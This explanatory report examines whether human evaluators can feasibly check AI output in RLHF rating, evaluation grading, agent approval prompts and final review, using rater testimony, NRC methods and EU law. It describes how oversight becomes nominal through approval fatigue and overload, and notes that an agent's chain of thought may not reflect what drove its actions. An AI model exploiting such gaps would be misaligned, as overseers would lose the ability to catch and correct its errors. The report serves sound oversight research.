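# Can people carry out the checks they are given on AI output, and what happens to oversight when they cannot?

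## What it means for a person to be able to check AI output

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what AI systems produce or do, and step in when something goes wrong, so that the remaining risk is acceptably small. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines it in roughly those terms. Much of this work is checking, in which someone reads an answer, a test result, a proposed action or a finished document and decides whether to accept it. AI companies rely on these checks and some laws require them, but that doesn't mean the person doing the check is able to do it.

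Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, rated the output of Google's AI products for a contractor called GlobalLogic. Varsha Bansal interviewed her and nine other current and former workers for a Guardian report, which Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Sawyer had ten minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day. A colleague's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another worker said a typical task consisted of a prompt, two responses, and guidelines for choosing the better response and marking violations. Reading two 500-word responses takes around four minutes, which leaves a rater with a ten-minute limit about six minutes to look up the factual claims, consult the guidelines and decide. Some of the material was also far outside the raters'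 fields. One rater had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, and said he knew nothing about either.

In this report, an *evaluator* is anyone who judges an AI output, and a *checking procedure* is the set of instructions the evaluator follows (what to look at, in what order, by what criteria, and within what time). GlobalLogic's raters had a checking procedure, but it's much less clear that they could carry it out.

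### Where people check, and what a missed error does

People check AI output in four main places, and the same oversight costs something different in each.

The first is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use those comparisons to build a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate any answer. The developers then train the original model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats building the reward model and training with it as the two critical components of RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places RLHF in "post-training", the stage after a language model has learned from a huge body of mostly web text.

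Checking AI output is still very manual work. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then use an instruction guide to rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's responses. If an evaluator prefers a fluent answer that contains an invented fact, that preference goes into the data. One such mistake among thousands of ratings has little effect. But when many evaluators miss the same kind of error, the reward model learns to give high scores to answers that contain it, and the trained model repeats the error in conversations that no evaluator reads.

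People also grade evaluations, the tests developers run to find out what a model can do or whether it is safe. Google told the Guardian that its raters' scores are one of many data points for measuring how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. If so, Sawyer's work is grading evaluations, not training. When a grader misses an error, the score is too high, and whoever relies on it makes a worse decision. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that benchmark scores can become the de facto justification for deploying a system.

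An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a company's database. Agents differ from earlier generative AI because they can act, as Casper and Mindermann (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Many agents therefore stop before certain actions and show the user an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or refuse that one action. In other set-ups, an automatic filter handles the routine actions and sends a person only those it could not settle, which is called *escalation*. If the approver misses an error, the agent carries out the mistaken action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorized payments among the possible results, some of which cannot be reversed. They also point out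 that the approver is usually the same person who wanted the job done, and so has to supervise the agent while trying to get the job finished.

The last kind of check is the review of finished work, such as a report, a piece of software, a legal filing, or a scientific paper. This is often the final check before someone relies on the work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. Peer reviewers had passed all of these papers. Missed errors like these can spread because other people build on the work. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the checking still to be done after an unexamined claim has been used in a later claim or decision. The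 claim may well be true, but each further step that depends on it makes an error more harmful and the claim's origin harder to trace.

### Feasible, reliable, effective

"Does the human review work?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

A procedure is *feasible* if the actual evaluators can complete it in the time and conditions they have. It is *reliable* if they carry it out correctly nearly every time. It is *effective* if it catches the errors that matter when followed as written.

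Suppose an evaluator has ten minutes to check an AI-written report with thirty references. They could confirm that each reference has an author, a year and a link that opens. This check is feasible and reliable, since most people could do it and would get it right almost every time. But it isn't effective, because it would pass a genuine paper that has nothing to do with the sentence citing it, which is probably the error the evaluator should worry about most. The evaluator could instead open every source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. That would be effective at catching the misused paper, but it isn't feasible with only twenty seconds per source.

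Checks can also be feasible one at a time but unreliable as a set. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition. The participants wrote the entries, so this is not a case of checking AI output, but the task is much the same. The organizers estimated twenty to thirty minutes per report, and Schipper found that about right. But Schipper read seven of the reports in one long evening, and a script that checked the scores for consistency showed that the standard had dropped by three quarters of a level over that time. Schipper notes that reading more carefully does not fix this.

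Agreement between evaluators can hide the same problem. When GlobalLogic's raters disagreed on a case, they met to reach a consensus, but one worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. The records would then show two matching ratings, which are weak evidence that either rater followed the guidelines.

Adding steps to a checking procedure can reduce the number of errors caught, because evaluators may follow the longer procedure less often. Suppose a procedure catches 90% of serious errors when an evaluator follows it in full and none otherwise, and evaluators follow it in full 60% of the time. The *detection rate*, the share of real errors that evaluators catch, is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. (The true rate could easily be lower, since evaluators are most likely to cut corners on long and difficult outputs, which may also contain more errors.) A designer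 who sees only the 90% will be tempted to add steps. If the extra steps raise that figure to 95% but reduce how often evaluators follow the procedure in full to 40%, the detection rate falls to 38%.

Much of the literature, including work by Langer and colleagues, uses "effective" more broadly than this, to describe oversight that actually reduces the risk enough. A procedure has to pass all three tests to be effective in that sense.

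Oversight is *nominal* when checks exist on paper but outputs pass without real scrutiny. In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, this is called "ceremonial" sign-off, in contrast to substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight", where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. Naito argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what the reviewers can handle.

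Nominal oversight is hard to detect from a record of approvals. If evaluators approve nearly everything, the model may be very good or the evaluators may not really be checking, and Kasneci and Kasneci caution against confusing the two. Telling them apart requires some independent knowledge of how often the AI is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing.

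### What a check uses up

Time is the resource that managers schedule, and it is the easiest to measure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets the natural minimum by requiring that the time allowed for a decision be longer than a competent reviewer needs.

A person can have enough time to check AI output and still run out of attention. Schipper had enough time for the seventh report but judged it by a different standard from the first. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated approval prompts stop looking closely at what they are approving. Each prompt might take only a few seconds to answer, so records of time spent would not reveal the problem.

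Evaluators rely on memory when they have to keep several things in mind to judge one. A rater has to remember the guidelines while reading the response, and one GlobalLogic worker said that the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to apply them consistently. Approving an agent's action is harder. To judge whether deleting a folder is sensible, the approver has to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and the current state of things. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces are not designed to help people keep track of all this.

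The rater with the astrophysics question lacked expertise. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* again sets a demanding standard, that a reviewer should be able to do the task without the AI. Many real arrangements fall well short of this. According to a TechCrunch report that Bansal cites, Google told its contractors in December 2024 that raters could no longer skip prompts because they lacked domain knowledge. Raters were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the knowledge for the rest.

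Even an expert with plenty of time needs access to evidence. Checking a factual report requires its sources, while checking an agent's work requires a record of what the agent did and often its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem in ordinary language before answering or acting. A chain of thought may reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out, but it can't fully replace other evidence because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, the written reasoning does not always reflect what drove the agent's behavior.

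Finally, an evaluator needs override authority, which *LAAF* defines as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. That right may mean little if managers punish people for using it. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, another GlobalLogic rater, was told at first that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later, in a meeting about productivity, she was told to "just get the numbers done". The rule against skipping prompts restricted a related kind of refusal, because raters could no longer decline outright when they felt unable to judge an output.

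Even with all six in place, the check can fail because the evaluator doesn't care to do it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control, and "fitting intentions" (wanting to do the job properly). The first three correspond roughly to authority, to evidence plus expertise, and to attention. A designer can't take the fourth for granted, even though a check doesn't use it up. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chooses responses at random or deliberately picks the worst one. The article also cites an internal document according to which OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. At that scale, some evaluators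 will have intentions that the procedure's designer did not plan for.

### More output and harder output

An organization can overload its evaluators by giving them more outputs to check or harder ones. Both can produce the same backlog, but they call for largely different remedies.

Checking more output of a familiar kind mainly takes more time and attention. If one evaluator can check twenty customer-service replies in an hour, two can check forty, and shorter shifts help reduce fatigue. An organization can hire only so fast, but hiring more evaluators does address the problem.

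Checking harder output mainly takes more expertise, memory and access to evidence. Ten raters who know no astrophysics are not much better at checking an astrophysics answer than one such rater. Extra time sometimes makes up for missing knowledge, but it takes a lot of extra time. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, or may be entirely beyond a researcher from another field.

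The number of items is a poor measure of the work involved in checking them. Naito compares a patent application that has three claims and a ten-page specification with one that has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references, though each counts as one application. Page counts can also mislead. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a short AI answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be quick to assess. Output from general-purpose models adds another difficulty, because the reader has to work out whether each passage is a reported fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation before knowing which standard to apply. Naito contrasts this with reading a thermometer, where the reader already knows that the number is a temperature.

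Recent mathematics shows both kinds of strain. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came out of a largely autonomous search by many AI agents. A computer can check such a proof against its formal statement, which removes a great deal of line-by-line work. People still have to judge whether the formal statement faithfully expresses the original problem and what the result adds to mathematical understanding, and few are qualified to do so. A month after that result, while mathematicians were still working through the long manuscript, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts across 372 families of problems. Celik and Al-Hashimi report that these were at different stages of verification, and that some have since needed revision or withdrawal.

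An AI agent's work can be hard to check because of the number of steps as well as their difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions, people cannot approve each one. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky and reversible the action is, along with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems.

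That last item belongs to *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose output they could not judge unaided. A second model might point out flaws in a long report, so that the evaluator has to assess only those flaws. This could save much time, and it may let a non-expert settle a question that would otherwise need an expert. It also gives the evaluator a second model to check. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the overseeing system.

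## The rule that a procedure must fit the people who carry it out

An instruction is no use to people who can't follow it. Philosophers, nuclear safety engineers and European lawmakers have each based a rule on this idea, but the rules differ. The philosophers' rule limits what anyone can reasonably tell a person to do. The engineers' rule requires evidence, usually from timed tests, that people can do what the instruction says. The lawmakers' rule puts duties on the organizations that build and use AI systems.

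### "Ought implies can"

The philosophical principle, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, is that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. For a rater with ten minutes to judge two 500-word answers, the argument is short:

1. If the rater ought to verify every claim in both answers, then the rater can verify every claim in both answers.
2. The rater can't do that in ten minutes.
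3. So it is false that the rater ought to verify every claim in both answers.

This argument is valid, but it shows only that the rater is not to blame. It doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a partial check is good enough. *The Regulative and the Theoretical in Epistemology* (Lockie, 2014) discusses a general form of this problem under the name "epistemic poverty". Someone can reason as responsibly as they are able to and still hold beliefs on very bad grounds, perhaps because they lacked the education to do better. The GlobalLogic rater who knew no astrophysics could have been conscientious and still have approved wrong answers.

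The argument is also no excuse for the rater's employer, which can arrange a proper check even when the rater can't perform one. The company can allow more time for the task or send it to an astronomer.

### Goldman's argument about rules for inquiry

In *Epistemics*, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman (1978) applied a related idea to the rules people follow when they try to find something out. He called for a "regulative theory of cognition", meaning a theory of how people should direct their own thinking. Markosovic (1987) explains in *The Idea of Epistemics* that Goldman was reacting against traditional theorists of knowledge, who had often written their rules for "ideal" thinkers and not for human beings with limitations.

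Goldman restated part of the case in *The Internalist Conception of Justification* (1980). In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Some rules for inquiry have the job of guiding a person who is deciding what to believe.
2. A rule can guide a person only if they can apply it while they are deciding, with the time, memory and knowledge they have at that moment.
3. Human time, memory and knowledge are limited, and logic alone can't tell us where the limits lie. Finding out takes psychology.
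4. So a rule that goes beyond those limits can't do its job, and the only way to know whether a rule goes beyond them is to study the people who will use it.
5. Whoever writes rules to guide inquiry should therefore suit them to the real capacities of the people who will follow them.

The first premise matters because Goldman did not think every principle serves this purpose. Some principles only state what makes a belief a good one. Goldman's own theory was that a belief is justified if it comes from processes that generally lead to the truth, and Goldman accepted that nobody can use this theory to decide what to believe. Lockie calls such principles theoretical and the other kind regulative. "Reject any report that contains a false claim" is a good theoretical principle for checking AI output, but it is nearly useless as an instruction because it doesn't tell the evaluator how to find the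 false claim. A designer needs a theoretical principle to score evaluators against and a separate procedure for them to follow.

The second premise depends on what "can" means, and the word has more than one sense. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr gives the example of bending backwards from a standing position to grasp one's own ankles. Carr can do this in the sense that a few years of stretching would make it possible, but can't in the sense that trying it today would end in a fall. Likewise, a rater who can't check an astrophysics answer this afternoon might be able to with a specialist's help or after earning a degree. Anyone who calls a check infeasible should therefore say what they are holding fixed, such as the rater's training or access to specialists.

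The third premise is easy to underrate because some impossible instructions look harmless. Suppose an evaluator must confirm that a report containing 140 separate claims doesn't contradict itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak in which an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. (The article describes the 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup> items to check as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The larger figure is 2<sup>140</sup>, the number of ways in which 140 beliefs can each be true or false.) Comparing just the pairs, at ten seconds each, would still take an evaluator 27 hours and would miss any contradiction that needs three claims to produce it. Real evaluators read the report once and catch whatever contradictions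 they happen to notice, which may be sensible but isn't what the instruction literally requires.

Some philosophers deny that "ought implies can" holds for beliefs, though Lockie describes them as exceptions. One reason for doubt is a delusion in which patients insist that one of their limbs belongs to somebody else. Carr explains that, in a sense, these patients can't believe what the evidence shows, yet most of us would still call their belief irrational. So we sometimes judge people's beliefs by standards they can't meet. This does little to weaken Goldman's argument, because that argument is about guidance. Even if the standard is correct, telling these patients to follow the evidence won't help them.

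### Time available and time required

Goldman's argument gives a designer a reason to study evaluators but no method for doing it. Nuclear engineers have a method that grew out of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which damaged the cables of safety systems meant to back each other up. US rules later required plants to keep such cables apart, for example with a barrier that resists fire for three hours. Some plants that lacked the barriers planned to send workers to operate the equipment by hand instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted that this might be safe, provided that the workers could do it in time.

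The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) explains how to show this. The analysis starts with the time available and the time required. The time available runs from the first sign that someone needs to act until harm would follow if nobody did. The time required is the time to work out what is wrong and decide what to do, plus the time to fetch any tools, walk to the place, do the job and confirm that it worked.

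The NRC counts an action as feasible if

time available > time to diagnose + time to act,

and a crew has demonstrated it. The action is also reliable only if different crews can dependably repeat it under varying conditions, so one success in three attempts would not be enough. Reliability therefore needs a further term:

time available > time to diagnose + time to act + extra time for whatever the demonstration left out.

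The extra time covers problems such as locked doors, stiff valves, smoke, slower crews and people correcting their own slips. An expert panel concluded that doubling the demonstrated time would reasonably cover these uncertainties. The NRC includes the panel's exercise to illustrate the reasoning and does not require doubling.

The method also applies to a task that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They asked volunteer experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants received two exercises with 41 answers each, the points the AI had given and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes to check whether the grades were right.

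That comes to 82 answers in 1,200 seconds, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful evaluator needs 45 seconds to read an answer, compare it with the solution and decide on the points. A designer would have to measure the real figure. All 82 answers would then take about 62 minutes, roughly three times the time available. Three evaluators who split the work evenly would need 20.5 minutes, which is 30 seconds over the limit. If the designer also doubles the time to allow for difficult answers and slower evaluators, the work takes 123 minutes in total and requires seven people.

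The NRC's other criteria carry over too, some more naturally than others.

| Criterion | In a plant fire | In the grading check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indications | Instruments show which action the plant needs, and whether it worked | Something points to the grades most likely to be wrong |
| Environment and equipment | Workers can reach the valve, and the fire hasn't damaged it | Evaluators can read the answers and change the points |
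| Communications | The control room and the workers can talk to each other | Evaluators can ask each other about borderline answers |
| Procedures and training | Written steps exist, and crews practice them | Evaluators know what counts as a wrong grade and have practiced on examples |
| Staffing | Enough people are on shift, and none of them is also fighting the fire | Enough evaluators are free, and none of them is also teaching a class |
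| Demonstration | A crew performs the action under realistic conditions | Evaluators check a realistic batch that contains known grading errors |

The participants noticed a gap themselves on several of these rows. They wanted a clearer account of their role, more insight into how the AI reached its decisions, and contact with other people doing the same work. Many had tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. This suggests that evaluators won't automatically drop an infeasible approach for a better one, though it wasn't a failed demonstration in the NRC's sense, because the researchers had asked them to try different approaches.

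A grading check differs from a fire in two important ways. Physics largely sets the deadline in a fire, but a manager usually sets the deadline for checking AI output and can often change it, so a rater's lack of time is normally someone's choice. AI checks are also harder to assess. A worker who opens a valve can see on a gauge that the water is flowing, but an evaluator who approves a bad grade sees exactly what they would have seen if the grade had been right. A demonstration therefore has to include errors that the organizers already know about.

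### Standards for designing around the user

Human-centred design standards apply the same rule to ordinary products. ISO 9241-11 defines usability in terms of specified users, goals and context of use, so a product that is usable for one group may not be usable for another. Under its companion, ISO 9241-210, designers start by understanding the users, their tasks and their surroundings, then revise the design after users have tried it. For a checking procedure, the specified user is the contractor on the night shift, so a trial with the research team that wrote the guidelines would show very little about whether the procedure is usable.

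The nuclear industry has its own guidance of this kind, which the NRC cites to support its staffing criterion. Under this guidance, reviewers are to confirm that staff can finish their tasks within the time and performance criteria, at a workload that strikes "a balance between a minimum level of vigilance and operator burden". Too little work is also a problem, because an evaluator who gets two alerts a week has plenty of time for each but may have stopped paying attention by the time the second arrives.

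Faas and colleagues add motivation to the list. They use a model from organizational psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people use and build their skills, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Someone could pass every timing test in the NRC's guide and still find the job so dull that they stop doing it properly. A timed trial with fresh volunteers is unlikely to reveal this, because boredom takes time to set in.

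### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. An AI that grades university exams would normally count as high-risk. The Act divides responsibility for this oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that it can "be effectively overseen by natural persons" while it is in use. The provider must supply the system so that its overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Article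 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

These articles come close to requiring that the check fit the person. They require that particular people be *able* to oversee the system, so a sign-off box and a job title aren't enough. But neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per day, and the list in Article 26 doesn't include time. A lawyer could reasonably argue that nobody oversees a system "effectively" in 15 seconds per case, or that "support" includes enough colleagues to share the work, but the text doesn't settle either point.

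The law also covers only some checks on AI output. In a seminar talk that Langer and colleagues summarize, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg says that oversight under these articles takes place during use and that private end users have no duty to perform it. The articles therefore don't cover people who rate answers to train a model, or people at home who approve the actions of their own AI agent. Lauber-Rönsberg also notes that the Act contains few technical specifications and leaves the choice of suitable measures mainly to the provider. At the time of the seminar, it was still an open question when such oversight counts as effective enough.

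As adopted in 2024, the Act set both articles to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI that forms part of certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the binding dates.

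The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more practical advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation. The paper distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which a person can substantively monitor the system, from "effective" oversight, which prevents harm or improves decisions. It mostly argues against assumptions that designers make too easily, such as that the system will hand over unusual cases, or that the person in charge has the authority to overrule it. When the UK's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020, for instance, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

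In that document, the EDPS advises organizations to presume that a decision is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, even if a human formally makes the decision. The organization then can't cite the human's signature as its safeguard, and has to apply effective oversight as though the system were acting alone.

The follow-up, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, appeared in May 2026. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. Its entries supply much of what Article 26 leaves out:

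- realistic time for each review, and a maximum workload for each shift
- no other tasks while a person is overseeing the system
- breaks for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions
- an up-to-date record of the skills each role needs
- authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- a fresh look at the oversight procedure whenever the system changes

The list would rule out much of what GlobalLogic's raters described, if it applied to them. But it includes no method for setting the numbers, so an institution could set a quota of 400 cases per shift and still comply. Under the NRC's comparison of time available with time required, the institution would also have to show that a person can handle 400 cases in a shift.

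The EDPS also sets a stricter rule in the introduction to the checklist. It treats a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or to avoid harm as defective, and says it should stay out of production until its developers have dealt with the risk. The EDPS gives no figure for "frequent". Reviewing a decision does not count as intervening, so an evaluator who reviews every decision and overturns one in a thousand intervenes rarely. If the evaluator has to overturn one in five, the organization is relying on people to make up for a system that doesn't work yet.

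### Can an unreachable ideal still guide people?

Some philosophers would not fit rules to people. They think a rule should describe perfect reasoning, and people should get as close to it as they can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two arguments for this view. Physicists learn a lot from models that ignore friction. And although nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, a reflective adult checks more of them than a young child does, and seems more rational for it. By the same reasoning, a company might keep the instruction "verify every claim" knowing that nobody will manage it, and hope that evaluators who aim for 100% will reach 60%.

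Getting closer to an ideal doesn't always make things better. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this for markets in 1956, in what they called the theory of second best. If one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, satisfying more of the others can make the outcome worse. For example, competition is normally better than monopoly, but if the monopolist is a polluting factory, competition would lower the price, raise output and increase the pollution, and the net effect could be harmful. Carr, who defends ideal norms, accepts a similar point about reasoning and warns that getting as close as possible to the ideal may not always be better.

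The same thing can happen with a check. Suppose a report has 30 references and the ideal procedure for each is to open the source (one minute), find the relevant passage (two minutes) and compare it with the claim (one minute). This takes two hours, but the evaluator has only 40 minutes.

One evaluator tries to stay close to the ideal procedure. They open all 30 sources, which takes half an hour, and then finish the remaining steps for three of them. A second evaluator follows a simpler rule and checks ten randomly chosen references completely. The first completes 36 of the 90 steps and the second only 30, so the first comes closer to the ideal. But suppose the error that matters is a genuine paper that doesn't support the claim. Only a finished check can find that error, so the first evaluator's 27 unfinished checks catch none. The first evaluator catches 10% of such errors, and the second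 catches a third.

If the main worry were invented references, the first evaluator would do better, because opening a source is enough to show whether it exists. The theory of second best only removes the assumption that partly following an ideal must be the next best option. It doesn't show that simple rules work better, so someone still has to compare the two procedures on real errors. That comparison should measure how well each procedure achieves the ideal, "every claim matches its source", but the ideal shouldn't also serve as the evaluator's instructions.

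### Does fitting the check to the evaluator lower the bar?

The opposite worry is that the rule is too lenient. An organization could hire people with little time and no expertise, write a procedure they can manage, and claim to have solved the problem.

Carr's account of "ought" explains why this is tempting. On this account, someone ought to do the best of the options that remain open, given the circumstances we hold fixed. A borrower ought to return her library books by six o'clock. Given that it is already 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, but the second is less demanding, and Carr notes that holding more circumstances fixed tends to have this effect.

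Google's reported rule against skipping prompts works this way. It is sensible for a rater who doesn't know the subject and can't skip the prompt to judge only the familiar parts, and doing so makes the procedure feasible. But the parts that nobody understood still haven't had a competent check.

Adjusting the target along with the procedure is a mistake, and Goldman kept the two separate. In his later theory of justified belief, as Markosovic describes it, a system of rules is right only if the thinking it permits produces a high enough proportion of true beliefs. That threshold is absolute, so it stays the same even if no human can reach it.

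For a check on AI output, the acceptable amount of harm should set the target. Suppose a fraction *e* of outputs contain a serious error, and the organization can accept at most a fraction *r* of outputs that go out with one. If the detection rate is *d*, then *e*(1 − *d*) of the outputs go out with an error, so the organization needs

*d* ≥ 1 − *r*/*e*.

If 2% of outputs contain a serious error and at most 0.2% may go out with one, evaluators have to catch 90% of these errors, regardless of their ability. If the best procedure they can carry out catches only 60%, 0.8% of outputs go out with a serious error. That is four times the limit, so the procedure isn't good enough, even though it fits the evaluators.

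The organization can then add evaluators. It would need two more even if each caught 60% of the errors the others missed, and people with the same training tend to miss the same errors. It can instead give the existing evaluators more time, or have the AI produce shorter, simpler output that they can judge more accurately. It can also improve the AI until only 0.5% of outputs contain a serious error, at which point a 60% detection rate is just enough. Or it can decide not to use the system.

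The NRC treats a failed demonstration similarly. Plant staff may change the route, store the equipment where they will need it or divide the work among more people, and then try again. They may also argue that they underestimated the time available, if they support this with analysis. They may not lower the standard for a safe shutdown to match what the crew managed. If the crew still can't do it in time, the plant has to protect itself by some other means, such as fire barriers with detectors and automatic sprinklers. Under the EDPS's rule about frequent intervention, the problem likewise goes back to the people who built the system.

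This answer only partly resolves the worry. The organization that pays for the evaluators often also chooses *r*, and it can avoid an inconvenient result by choosing a larger number. An institution that fills in the EDPS checklist assesses itself, whereas a nuclear plant that wants an exemption has to show its evidence to a regulator.

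## Comparing the work a check demands with what people can supply

The NRC's comparison of time available with time required covers one action at a time. An organization that checks AI output usually faces a steady stream of it, so it has to compare totals for a day or a week. Naito writes the condition as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the time a reviewer needs for one output at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available at that depth. The left side is the load and the right side is the capacity. When load exceeds capacity, evaluators have to leave some outputs unread or read all of them less carefully.

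### Adding up the hours

Suppose a company's AI writes 200 reports a day of 1,500 words each, and one evaluator has six hours a day to read them. Brysbaert's review, *How many words do we read per minute?*, combines 190 studies and estimates that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading all 300,000 words once takes 1,261 minutes, or 21 hours. The evaluator can read 29% of the reports, and the company needs four evaluators just to read them all.

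Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the true figure could be from 17 to 29 hours. People reading English as a second language are slower, which matters to a company that recruits evaluators around the world. Telling everyone to read faster probably won't help much. Brysbaert finds no evidence that readers can choose between different speeds, except by scanning a text for something in particular instead of reading it.

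Even these estimates are generous, because they assume that checking a report takes no longer than reading it. Some old reading tests come closer to measuring checking, because students had to read short paragraphs and mark a word near the end that didn't fit. They managed about 309 words a minute on very easy paragraphs in a test lasting under two minutes, and 212 on a longer test with college-level paragraphs. On another test, the average was 154 words a minute for students tested in 1928 and 130 for students tested in 1978. At 130 words a minute, the 200 reports would take 38 hours, and one evaluator would cover 16% of them. The students' task was also easier than checking an AI's report, because a false claim usually makes sense in context.

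The evaluator also has to look things up. If each report needs six minutes on top of the reading, to trace two claims to their sources and make a decision, *L* rises to 12.3 minutes. The load is then 41 hours a day, and the company needs seven evaluators. (The six minutes is a guess for the sake of the example.)

Naito cites a study by Frakes and Wasserman (2017) of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Having less time pushed them towards approval, perhaps because an examiner who rejects an application has to write out the reasons. Many checks on AI output have the same imbalance, since a reviewer can approve with one click but has to explain an objection.

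### When the load grows every year

Load that grows by a fixed percentage each year will eventually overtake any capacity that stays fixed, and also any capacity that grows by a fixed number of hours a year. If the load grows at a yearly rate *g* and an organization multiplies a fixed capacity by *k*, it postpones the overload by

ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If the load grows 30% a year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 years, so doubling the capacity delays a shortfall by 2.6 years. In the reading example, four evaluators supply 24 hours of reading a day against a load of 21 hours, which is enough for six months at that growth rate. Eight evaluators would be enough for just over three years.

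Slowing the growth helps more. At 15% a year instead of 30%, the same doubling lasts five years. Hiring can also keep up with 30% growth, but only if the number of evaluators grows by 30% every year, which means almost four times as many people after five years.

Growth of this order has occurred in some places. Naito reports that mathematicians posted 33.5% more papers to the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. Neither figure measures review load directly. Many preprints never go to a reviewer, and a single month of patent applications doesn't establish a trend.

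A more accurate AI won't necessarily reduce the pressure on oversight. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, because 3 × ½ = 1.5.

Naito proposes capping what enters review. An institution fixes the total time its reviewers spend in a period, say 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next. To choose the cap, it plots past workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, and sets the cap below the point where errors start to rise. The cap protects reviewers from overload, but it doesn't shorten the queue. If submissions keep growing by 30% a year, the institution must admit a smaller share of them each year to keep the queue stable.

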